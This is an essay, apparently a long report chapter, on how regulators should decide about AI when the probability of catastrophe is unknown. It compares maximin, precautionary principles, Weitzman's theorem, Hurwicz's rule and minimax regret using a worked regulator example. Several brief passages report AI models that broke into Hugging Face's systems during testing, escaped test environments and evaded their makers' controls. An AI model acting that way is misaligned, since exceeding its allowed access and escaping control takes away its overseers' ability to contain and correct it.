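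Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also be worthwhile if the risk is high. In the regulator's example, either test would settle the decision by itself, but the two give opposite answers. Restricting the system fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it wastes 60 if the risk is zero. Allowing it is worth −910 if the risk is 10%, so that option fails the reader's test. Only measures that sacrifice very little and still reduce a large danger could pass both. A regulator should adopt those, but would still face the hard decision of whether to restrict the system.

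### Learning from harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, starts from unknown outcomes rather than unknown probabilities. Europe and the United States have approached AI through risk management, which means identifying what could go wrong and trying to prevent it. Howell thinks this probably works for older software that follows fixed rules. But generative AI keeps adapting, and people use it within societies that nobody fully understands, so Howell argues that it will have effects that nobody could have foreseen and that risk management can't prevent.

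Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. Howell argues that governments should write rules for specific uses of AI instead of general ones, and should concentrate on remedying harm when it happens. Insurance might do this better than rules that assume knowledge nobody has.

This is sensible for many harms. If an AI system gives patients bad advice about a drug, the hospital can compensate them, other hospitals can learn from the mistake, and a rule about medical advice needn't affect people who use AI to translate novels. A general rule written before anyone understood the problem would probably have missed it and might have hindered the translators.

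None of this works for extinction. Nobody would be left to claim compensation or to learn anything. Insurers can pay for a burnt house because thousands of other houses didn't burn, but extinction would strike every customer at once. The threat of damages would stop adding deterrence well before that point. A disaster that killed a million people might already cost a company everything it owns, leaving it no further financial reason to avoid one that killed everybody.

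People could still learn from smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Suppose each new generation of AI systems has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk over 20 generations is then about 18%. If lessons from minor accidents halve the risk with each generation, the total is only about 2%. But half of that 2% comes from the first generation, before anyone has learned anything. The lessons may also come too late if each generation is more dangerous than the last or fails in a new way.

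Rules for specific uses also fail to cover models that are dangerous before anybody uses them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested, so a rule about medicine or banking would not have covered them. To cover such models, a government needs rules about how companies develop and test AI.

Howell is right that no list of harms will be complete, but precautions such as a reliable off switch don't depend on a complete list. The case for learning from experience is strongest for harms that are small, local and repeatable, and it no longer holds where a single failure would leave no chance to apply the lesson.

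### Whether unknown harms and benefits cancel

A regulator might also decide to ignore the unlisted effects of AI. Nobody can tell whether they would be good or bad, so perhaps they cancel out, leaving only the known costs and benefits to compare.

People accept this reasoning in everyday life. Someone who takes a later bus may delay a stranger, change whom that stranger meets, and so affect which children are born a century from now. One of those children might become a tyrant or find a cure for malaria. The passenger has no more reason to expect one than the other, so people reasonably ignore both possibilities when choosing a bus.

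*My thoughts on AI safety*, by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, gives some reason to go ahead with new technologies despite radical uncertainty. Smith points out that people can argue that almost any technology will lead to some unforeseen catastrophe. Genetic engineering might kill everyone, and video games might absorb people so much that they stop having children. Even universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have set humanity on a path to dying out gradually. If the mere possibility of disaster were reason enough to stop, nobody would ever invent anything.

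But the unknowns cancel exactly only if allowing the AI system and restricting it are equally good on average whenever something unlisted happens. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a surprise, and good and bad surprises are equally likely. If a good one would raise the value of allowing the system by 1,000 and a bad one would lower it by 1,000, they cancel. If a bad one would lower it by 10,000, good ones would have to be ten times as likely as bad ones to cancel them. If they were still only equally likely, surprises would reduce the expected value of allowing the system by 225, far more than the 21.6 by which it beats restriction at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

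The argument therefore holds only if the good and bad outcomes are equally likely and equally large. Cowen mentions that AI could help with other existential risks, which would make the potential benefits as large as the potential harms.

They need not be equally likely, though. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by then at less than 5%. Suppose AI accounts for 4 of the 8.5 percentage points, leaving 4.5 for wars, pandemics and everything else. AI would then break even only if it cut the risk from those other causes by almost half, from 8.5% to 4.5%. It might cut that risk by more or less, and finding out which requires looking at the evidence.

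Choosing a bus is different because there is no evidence to consider. With AI there are specific reasons for both hope and fear, including systems that have already evaded their makers' controls. People have to weigh these reasons, and it would be a coincidence if they came out exactly equal.

### Useless action and unjustified action

Another of Cowen's arguments for going ahead is that nobody can do much about AI. In 2023 he saw no prospect of international cooperation and thought that waiting would only let China set the terms. The Free Press summarised a column he wrote for it in March 2026 by saying that slowing AI is tempting for the government but that "our enemies" won't do the same. That August, when a friend asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, Cowen answered "Not much". He expects that even if some AI companies go bankrupt, the technology will keep growing, as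 the internet did after the dot-com crash.

This is a claim that action would be useless, while Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is about whether it would be justified. In the regulator's example, let *p* again be the probability that the system would cause a catastrophe if allowed, and let *q* be the probability that restricting it would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Restriction costs 60 whether or not it works, so it is the better choice when *p* × *q* is above 0.59%. People who think restriction is unjustified doubt that anyone has a good enough estimate of *p*, and people who think it is useless believe that *q* is small.

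If *p* is 3%, restriction is worthwhile if it has at least a 20% chance of working. If it has only a 10% chance, *p* must be at least about 6%. The argument that action is useless therefore has force even when everybody agrees on the danger. It depends on confident predictions about technology, companies and foreign governments, not on uncertainty about AI catastrophe, and such predictions are hard to reconcile with Cowen's view that nobody can see far ahead.

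The evidence on *q* is mixed. Amodei has called for slower progress, and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model shows that a leading company can slow itself down for some weeks. It doesn't show that all the leading companies and their governments could do so for years.

The two doubts also call for different research. A reliable way to check China's compliance with an agreement on AI would raise *q* but provide no information about *p*, while a better test for deception in AI systems would mainly help to estimate *p*. Both doubts remain even if people stop quoting numbers. Harford questions whether swapping estimates of doom is a useful way to begin, but he still thinks there are serious conversations to have about how to regulate AI and stop it from killing everyone.

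Treating an unknown *q* as zero is a mistake for the same reason that treating an unknown *p* as zero is. Since *p* can't be more than 100%, a regulator who knew nothing about the danger could reject restriction only if *q* were below 0.59%. The regulator would have to be nearly certain that restriction would fail, which is a strong claim about politics.

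## Arguments that radical uncertainty favours caution

Unknown odds can also seem to favour caution. Most arguments for this view concern Knightian uncertainty rather than ignorance, because extinction is an identifiable outcome. The simplest is maximin, which Gardiner's core precautionary principle limits to cases that meet certain conditions.

### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

AI meets the condition that nobody has reliable probabilities, since none of the published estimates is well founded. Extinction is also clearly an outcome people can hardly accept. In a 2025 paper on types of AI risk and the precautionary principle, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds another such outcome, in which people could survive but lose so many resources to AI systems that the average human life goes unacceptably badly. She thinks this could be as bad as extinction.

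The threat also has to be credible. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such opinions are weak evidence for any particular probability but better evidence that the idea makes scientific sense. The incidents of 2026, in which AI models got out of test environments, show that one early step towards losing control can happen. The threat is therefore credible if the word only means that the idea makes scientific sense. Someone who takes it to mean "not extremely improbable" could still disagree, because Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the later steps.

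The condition about gains is much harder to meet. It requires people to care very little about anything above the minimum they can be sure of. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". People with incurable diseases, for example, would care a great deal about such gains.

Gardiner thought that climate change met this condition because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable for the world economy. A similar argument works for some restrictions on AI. In the regulator's example, a 60-day wait means a loss of about 5, which most people could probably accept. A permanent ban on more powerful systems would give up every later benefit, and it is hard to imagine people caring little about all of them. Gardiner's principle may therefore support a short delay but not a ban.

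This brings back Sunstein's objection that the principle is trivial. The principle does rule out ignoring every danger that lacks a probability, since someone who did so would refuse to pay even $1 to remove one. But it doesn't help decide whether to take expensive precautions, which are the ones people argue about.

Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein remarks that such examples now "look badly out of date". A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. But strict rules on these crops could have deprived very poor people of cheap food, so the gains from growing them were not small for everyone. People who apply his conditions to AI could make the same mistake if the benefits they dismiss would go mainly to others.

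### Maximin when the gains are large

Tokson defends maximin for AI without requiring that the gains be small. He imagines scientists telling the head of a US agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, although they can't say how likely this is. He thinks the agency should act. In his view, regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is justified even when its costs and benefits are uncertain, and is better than waiting until someone can measure them.

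But his argument fits maximin poorly. He allows for weighing AI's uncertain benefits against its uncertain harms, which a regulator using maximin never does. He also supports basic safety requirements, which make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Suppose such requirements lower the value of every outcome by 5 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 3% to 1%. They raise the expected value of allowing the system from −203 to −6. But the worst outcome is now −10,005, slightly below the −10,000 without them, so maximin ranks allowing the system with requirements last.

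Tokson can defend safety requirements without maximin. He needs only the weaker claim that officials shouldn't treat an unmeasured danger as no danger, and some reason to think that the requirements' burdens are small relative to the protection they offer.

Sunstein argues that the objection that maximin is infinitely risk averse fails when nobody knows the odds. In one of his examples, the first option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd only because the terrible outcome is known to be extremely unlikely. Under Knightian uncertainty the probabilities are unknown, so maximin cannot be faulted for ignoring them.

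The charge is stronger if people know that the probability lies in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Allowing the AI system would then be worth between 95 and 98, far more than the 40 from restricting it.

Even when nobody knows any odds, guarding against every possible catastrophe leaves nothing for likelier disasters. Sunstein's version of this budget problem has a thousand dangers, but far fewer could credibly threaten all of humanity. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) lists seven that might be as bad as a climate catastrophe, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". If ruling out each danger costs 60 and a society can spend 600, ruling out these seven and climate catastrophe would cost 480 and leave 120 for likelier disasters. The budget problem is therefore less serious for extinction than for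 disasters in general, unless people count each imagined route to extinction as a separate danger.

Sunstein's own approach weighs the worst cases against what people lose by avoiding them, so it can support either choice. Suppose one option leads to 10 or −5 and another to 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst case is less bad. That makes sense if the gap between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if the gap hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10.

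Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of catastrophe are unknown and waiting is imprudent. He thinks such measures would help people sleep at night, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions ("well, so be it"). But he doesn't say that everyone must support them, and he describes his closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help". For AI, whether waiting is imprudent depends on how soon dangerous systems could arrive and whether anyone could withdraw them.

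### When restriction also has a catastrophic worst case

Restricting AI might itself end in disaster. Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* (2025) reports that Bach, a cognitive scientist, is more afraid of people failing to build AI than of their building it too fast. He thinks climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's own self-destructive behaviour are more likely to kill everyone than AI is. If AI could prevent one of these disasters, the regulator's table looks like this:

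| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −10,000 (AI causes a catastrophe) |
| Restrict | 40 | −10,000 (a catastrophe that AI would have prevented) |

The worst outcomes are equal, so maximin gives a tie. A common tie-break compares the next-worst outcomes, which are 100 for allowing the system and 40 for restricting it, and this favours allowing it. Sunstein similarly recommends the option with the better upside when the downsides are about equal. Minimax regret also narrowly favours allowing the system, because the regulator's greatest possible regret is 10,040 from allowing it and 10,100 from restricting it.

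The regulator can still compare expected values if it has probabilities for both rows. Let *p* now be the probability of a catastrophe from any cause if the regulator allows the system, and *r* the probability if it restricts the system. Allowing is better when 100 − 10,100*p* is greater than 40 − 10,040*r*, which is true unless *p* is at least about 0.6 percentage points higher than *r*.

Ties like this are easy to produce, which is a serious weakness in maximin. A large enough asteroid could hit the Earth whatever the regulator decides, so extinction is a possible outcome of almost any policy. To get an answer from maximin, the regulator has to leave out catastrophes that the choice wouldn't affect.

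Supporters of restriction can also ask for a credible account of how AI would prevent the other disaster. AI might well help stop a pandemic, but it is less clear what it could do about a supervolcano. titotal cites an estimate that the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone during a one-year delay is about 1 in 700,000. The risk of other catastrophes is therefore a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a short delay.

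### When to stop investigating

A regulator can restrict AI while it funds research. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) asks when such research should end. For ordinary hazards, agencies set a somewhat arbitrary standard, such as the evidence a company needs to license a drug, because at some point deciding becomes more important than learning more. Munthe can't see when that point would come if the possible harm is extinction, because there is always more to learn and the stakes seem to justify any expense. Each existential risk could therefore use up all the time and money that people could spend on anything else.

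Munthe compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise a religion because even a small chance of eternal torment outweighs any earthly cost. He asks why people who worry about existential risks don't all go to Mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström gave three answers:

- Religions give conflicting instructions. Munthe replies that existential risks also compete with one another for attention and money.
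- Religious threats have much less evidence behind them. Munthe replies that any line between enough evidence and too little is arbitrary.
- People who worry about existential risks are asking only for moderate research. Munthe replies that they have to explain why moderate research is enough if the stakes are so high.

His second reply is the least convincing. People can tell that some cases are far apart even if they can't say exactly where the line falls. Researchers can examine AI systems that have evaded controls, but they have nothing similar to examine in the case of hell.

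In the regulator's example, the value of research is also limited. Restricting the system guarantees 40 and the best possible outcome is worth 100, so even research that settled everything at once could add at most 60, whatever the odds. The value of research can seem unlimited only if the harm is infinite or there is no safe option. A country that can't stop foreign companies from building dangerous AI has no safe option. Its situation is more like facing an approaching asteroid, and research that might prevent the catastrophe could be worth thousands.

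One way Munthe suggests to limit the sacrifices made for precaution is to find an option that is "good enough" and treat any further sacrifices as much harder to justify. If people already lived for 300 years, for example, they would have little reason to accept new dangers to live for 400, whereas people who lived for only 30 might accept more. But he admits that nobody has worked out what counts as good enough.

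He slightly prefers the second solution, fixing an end point before starting. He thinks people are reluctant to begin vague, open-ended projects and reluctant to abandon them once they have begun. A fixed limit helps with both, even if it is a little arbitrary. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a limit of this kind. To make it work, the government would have to decide in advance what happens if the tests are still inconclusive on the last day.

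### The Challenger launch

Some arguments for caution don't use maximin. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a rule from ordinary safety work: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing all seven crew.

Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned managers six months before the launch that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 when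 the physicist Richard Feynman asked them.

Price argues that when wrongly dismissing a warning would be much worse than a false alarm, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many patients as possible heart attack cases to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts do the opposite, because the mistake they most want to avoid is convicting an innocent person. Price criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that described concern about AI extinction as fearmongering, arguing that its editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the danger.

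The *Challenger* comparison has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while AI researchers are mostly making predictions about systems that nobody has built. Price thinks the two cases differ only in degree in their lack of good probabilities, because nobody had run large trials of shuttle launches either. But the engineers had data on the seals. The example is also famous because the warning came true, so it isn't evidence of how often such warnings are right. And NASA would have lost little by waiting for warmer weather, so the case supports a short delay much better than a long one.

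A warning can also be worth taking seriously without justifying the loss of large benefits. Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that the risk from AI that could destroy humanity should be no higher than that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. This limit is about 59,000 times lower than the regulator's break-even probability because it ignores AI's benefits. It is also unclear why the same probability should be acceptable when so many more people could die. If an accident kills 100 people, matching the expected deaths per flight would require the chance of human extinction to be below 1 in 800 trillion, which no test of an AI system could establish.

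A rule like this might also let people block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Since those numbers are so poorly founded, he would be safer saying that nobody has shown the probability to be tiny. That weaker claim is enough to justify further investigation, though not every restriction.

### Weitzman's theorem

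Using climate change as his main example, Weitzman argued mathematically that catastrophes can matter more when people know less about how likely they are. Suppose future living standards follow a bell curve whose spread people have to estimate from past observations. Extreme events are rare, so the observations contain little information about them. When people allow for every spread that fits the data, the combined distribution has fatter tails than a bell curve, so extreme outcomes are more likely.

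| How people know the spread | Chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below average |
|---|---|
| They know it exactly | 1 in 3.5 million |
| They estimate it from 100 observations | About 1 in 800,000 |
| They estimate it from 10 observations | About 1 in 3,700 |

More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem. In the model, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of a little extra consumption rises. The product of the two therefore keeps growing, and there is no limit to how much people should give up now to secure one more unit of future consumption. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and described it as a generalised precautionary principle. It implies the reverse of the safe uncertainty fallacy, because the less people know about a tiny probability of catastrophe, the more reason they have to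 take it into account.

To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption that depends on λ, a parameter for how highly people value the survival of civilisation. For one person's life, he takes λ to be about 100 times yearly consumption, and he expects it to be much higher for civilisation. With his preferred level of risk aversion, people should be willing to pay a share λ*q*/(1 + λ*q*) of their consumption to remove a probability *q* of catastrophe. If *q* is 0.5%, that share is 83% when λ is 1,000 but only 33% when λ is 100. The answer therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

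Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the other dangers on his list, but said this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He considered asteroids less worrying because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions. On this point AI is more like climate change, since people have very little experience of what advanced systems could do.

In his reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem relies on very strong assumptions. One is that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. People who accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

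The theorem also requires very fat tails. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, especially in poor countries, but he estimated that the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they wouldn't affect what people should do.

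The economic history is poor evidence about AI because recessions and civil wars differ in kind from human extinction. The objection to infinite harm is more important. In the regulator's table, a catastrophe counts as −10,000, so the expected loss is limited, but the break-even probability still depends on the number chosen. Nordhaus rejects applying the theorem to climate change but still thinks people should pay careful attention to extreme events, such as "robotic enslavement".

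### Small risks that add up

Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the precautionary principle can give conflicting answers if regulators have to decide about AI systems one at a time. Suppose a regulator takes precautions only against risks of at least 1%, and each new system adds a risk of 0.1%. The regulator allows every system, but the total risk from 100 of them is about 9.5%, so the same principle requires caution about the whole series. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the systems separately or together.

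This problem mainly affects principles with a threshold. With expected value, the benefits of 100 systems add up along with the risks, so the two ways of counting are less likely to conflict. But a regulator facing Knightian uncertainty can't use expected value.

Vredenburgh also borrows a distinction between decisive risks, which come from a single abrupt event, and accumulative risks, in which many uses of AI gradually weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. She compares the second kind to a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash for decades, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so no failure prompted stricter rules until it was too late. Accumulative AI risks may also build up without a warning accident. She suggests that governments develop something like the stress tests central banks use.

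She doubts that politicians will consider the whole series of AI decisions, because their thinking about climate change is short-term. The alternative is to deploy AI and hope that an accident frightens people into banning dangerous systems. But a regulator who deliberately allowed such an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to destroy humanity.

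Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that people who could lose everything should consider the combined risk of repeated exposures. They compare extinction to the ruin of a gambler who runs out of money and can't keep playing. Someone who repeatedly takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin has a 63% chance of ruin within 10,000 attempts and more than a 99% chance within 50,000. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. They also count the harm as infinite because ruin is permanent, so no benefit can outweigh it. They therefore want anyone who proposes a risky activity to show that it is almost certainly safe.

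Nassim Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system. They would mostly leave nuclear energy to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an accident does local damage. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants. AI models that people can copy and connect to one another seem closer to the crops than to a nuclear plant.

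Ruin becomes certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. The total can stay low if, for example, lessons from minor accidents halve the risk with each generation of AI systems. If extinction counts as an infinite harm and restricting AI also leaves some chance of it, both options have an infinite expected harm and the regulator can't compare them.

Taleb and colleagues are more convincing about doubt. They think people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, not less, because greater uncertainty can make ruin more likely. Suppose an activity has an average outcome of 100, and anything below zero means ruin. If the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 32,000. If people trust their model less and double the standard deviation to 50, the chance rises to about 1 in 44. Extremely good outcomes also become more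 likely, but they can't undo ruin.

The same reasoning counts against the idea that AI's unknown harms and benefits cancel out. But it assumes that doubt leaves the average outcome unchanged, which may not hold. For example, someone who was almost sure that AI would cause extinction, and then lost confidence in the argument for that view, should become less worried.

Taleb and colleagues also warn against trying to prevent ruin by adding something new, because it may create its own dangers. They prefer to remove the source of the danger or to put up barriers that keep failures local. They compare growing genetically modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and point out that there are simpler ways to reduce hunger. Similar reasoning would count against building powerful AI to protect humanity from other disasters, at least where simpler protections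 exist. It fits better with slowing development or keeping AI systems separate from one another. But enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful new international authority, which would carry its own risks.

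## Decision rules for partly known probabilities

Sunstein thinks regulators rarely know nothing about the odds of catastrophe, which is the case that arguments about maximin are usually about. They can often estimate a probability by counting past cases. When they can't, they may be able to assign probabilities to the possible probabilities, or at least give a range. He suggests, for example, that the probability of a catastrophic outcome from a pandemic or climate change might be above 2% but below 30%. For a question closer to pure Knightian uncertainty, such as whether at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years, he would say only that the probability is above 0% and below 100%.

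If the probability of an AI catastrophe can only be bounded, the regulator needs decision rules that work on a range. Suppose the probability lies between 0.38% and 3%, the two medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Nobody has shown that it does, so this range is only an illustration.

### When the break-even point lies inside the range

Break-even analysis is the least controversial way to use a range of estimates. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, Sunstein says the agency should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the cost.

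In the AI example, however, the break-even probability of 0.59% lies inside the range, so allowing the system beats restricting it at the bottom of the range (61.6 against 40) but not at the top (−203 against 40). Unless researchers can narrow the range, the regulator needs some other reason to favour one part of it.

### Choosing a point in the range

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule called maxmin expected utility. The regulator finds the lowest expected value each option could have at any probability in the range, and picks the option for which this lowest value is highest:

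Value of an option = the minimum of its expected value, for *p* between 0.38% and 3%

For allowing the system, the minimum is −203, at 3%. For restricting it, the minimum is 40, so the regulator restricts.

Unlike maximin, this rule responds to evidence about the odds. If researchers lowered the top of the range to 0.5%, the minimum for allowing the system would rise to 49.5 and the regulator would allow it. The rule also fits the bets that Ellsberg reported. Someone who thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls values a $100 bet on either red or black at $40, and so prefers the known urn, where either bet is worth $50.

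But the rule uses only the top of the range, so the regulator would still restrict the system if good evidence lowered the bottom from 0.38% to zero. Anyone who can persuade officials to accept a higher upper limit therefore has a great deal of influence.

A rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 also gives some weight to the best case. If α is the weight on the worst case, then

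Value of an option = α × its lowest expected value + (1 − α) × its highest expected value

For allowing the system, this comes to 61.6 − 264.6α, which falls below 40 once α exceeds about 8%. A regulator who gave 90% of the weight to the best case would still restrict the system, because the worst case is 243 below 40 and the best case is only 21.6 above it.

Minimax regret can be calculated in two ways, and they use different information. The simpler one is the earlier comparison of the outcomes in the table, which favoured restriction (a regret of 60 against 10,040) and makes no use of the range. The other way compares expected values at each probability in the range:

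Regret at *p* = the highest expected value of any option at *p* − the expected value of the chosen option at *p*

The maximum regret is then 21.6 for restricting, when *p* is 0.38%, and 243 for allowing, when *p* is 3%. The regulator again chooses to restrict, but the margin is much smaller.

In this example, each rule that uses the range amounts to picking one probability from it and calculating the expected value as usual. Maxmin expected utility uses 3%. Hurwicz's rule uses the point a fraction α of the way from 0.38% to 3%. Minimax regret across the range uses the midpoint, 1.69%. The rules reduce to single probabilities here because there are only two options and their values change linearly with *p*. A regulator who says that nobody can give a probability, and then adopts one of these rules, still acts as if one number were right and needs to defend the rule as they would the number.

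Under minimax regret, unlike the other rules, adding a plan that the regulator won't choose can also change the choice between the existing plans. Suppose an official adds a third plan, subsidising the system so that everyone adopts it at once, which is worth 300 at 0.38% and −1,000 at 3%. The greatest regret from restricting is now 260, because the regulator could have had 300 instead of 40. The greatest regret from allowing the system without a subsidy is still 243. The regulator therefore switches from restricting to allowing without a subsidy, although the value of each is unchanged.

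Economists who study climate change have used both kinds of rule. Cai (2025) reviews their work in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* and considers decisions based on the worst case often too conservative and minimax regret less so. In the regulator's example, minimax regret is less conservative only if the regulator calculates regret across the range.

### When restriction removes only part of the danger

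All these verdicts assume that restricting the system removes the danger completely. If restriction works only with probability *q*, its expected value is 40 − 10,100 × (1 − *q*) × *p*, and it is the better choice when *p* × *q* is above 0.59%, the same threshold as before. The table shows how the verdicts change as restriction becomes less effective.

| Rule | *q* = 100% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 25% | *q* = 10% | Restricts if *q* is |
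|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | No answer | No answer | No answer | Allow | Never |
| Maxmin expected utility | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Allow | Above 20% |
| Minimax regret across the range | Restrict | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Above 35% |
| Hurwicz, with α at 25% | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Above 57% |
| Minimax regret on outcomes | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Above zero |
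| Maximin | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Exactly 100% |

Under Hurwicz's rule, the weight α that the regulator must put on the worst case to justify restriction rises quickly as restriction becomes less effective. If restriction prevents half the danger, α must exceed about 31%. If it prevents a quarter, α must exceed about 76%. If it prevents less than about 20%, even complete pessimism doesn't justify restriction, and every rule that uses the probability range favours allowing the system.

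The two rules that ignore the range give much stranger results. With minimax regret on outcomes, the regulator restricts the system even if restriction has only a one-in-a-million chance of working, because missing that chance would cause the greatest regret. With maximin, the regulator allows the system even if restriction has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Even a rough range for *p* is therefore valuable, because it lets the regulator account for how well restriction would work. If restriction could also cause a catastrophe, the regulator would need a second range for that risk.

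The table also shows how two cautious people can disagree even when they accept the same range for *p* and the same rule. One may expect other countries to copy the system whatever the regulator does, and so put *q* at 10% and want to allow it, while the other wants to restrict it.

### Farber's advice to regulators

The legal scholar Daniel Farber has proposed bringing some of these rules into ordinary government practice. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022), he criticises the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, for treating dangers that nobody can quantify as an afterthought. That version lets agencies present several scenarios when they can't estimate probabilities, but it gives no advice on how to construct the scenarios and little on how to use them. Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose probability is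 hard to estimate because it has no precedent. He argues that an analysis could be seriously skewed if it gives such outcomes little attention.

He proposes starting from the wording that agencies already use to describe uncertainty in environmental impact statements, since officials and courts are familiar with it, and adding specific methods for making the decision. He particularly likes Hurwicz's approach, which he reduces to three questions:

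1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to be worth considering?
2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

Farber argues that politicians and members of the public can understand these questions because the arithmetic is simple. Elected or appointed officials make the value judgment instead of leaving it hidden in an expert's model. Legislators and journalists can see which weight an agency chose and ask why.

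This is an advantage, but the third question is hard to answer when the worst outcome is extinction. If the regulator applies the weight to the outcomes in the table, 100 and −10,000, instead of to expected values, it restricts the system once α exceeds 0.59%. This is the same as the break-even probability, because a weight on the worst outcome enters the sum in the same way as a probability would. An official who felt 99% optimistic would restrict the system and one who felt 99.5% optimistic would allow it, but few people could say which of these describes their attitude.

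Farber also discusses a method by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji for decision-makers who can say how likely each probability is to be right. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 95% chance that the right figure is 0.38% and a 5% chance that it is 3%. Allowing the system is then worth 48.4 on average, more than the 40 from restricting it. But a regulator who dislikes not knowing which figure is right can give extra weight to the bad case. If every unit below 40 counts double, the value of allowing the system in the bad case falls from −203 to −446. The average falls to 36.2, so the regulator restricts the system. Farber thinks this method works best when people know all the possible models and are unsure only which one is correct. For AI, the 95% would be as hard to justify as the 0.38%.

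Some economists regard it as irrational to avoid unknown odds. Farber replies that this may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know for certain what could be in the urn, but is often reasonable elsewhere. When two models of the same situation have completely different implications, people probably don't understand the situation, and both models may be wrong. In his example, planning is much harder when nobody knows from one day to the next who is in charge of a foreign country than when its leader is known to be capricious. This is a good argument for some extra caution about AI, where forecasters differ so widely, but it doesn't determine how much.

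Farber doesn't expect one method to suit every decision. He calls the choice among them "an embarrassment of riches" and mainly wants agencies to explain which method they used and why. This would help with AI, since a reader who knew that an agency had used maxmin expected utility could see that its decision depended on the upper limit.

### Testing policies against many futures

The methods so far look for the best option on a short list. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, is a way to improve the list. Analysts use a computer to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for policies that do reasonably well under most of them, identify the conditions in which those policies fail, redesign the policies to cope, and test them again. Farber compares this to stress-testing, except that analysts also check how policies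 perform when things go well.

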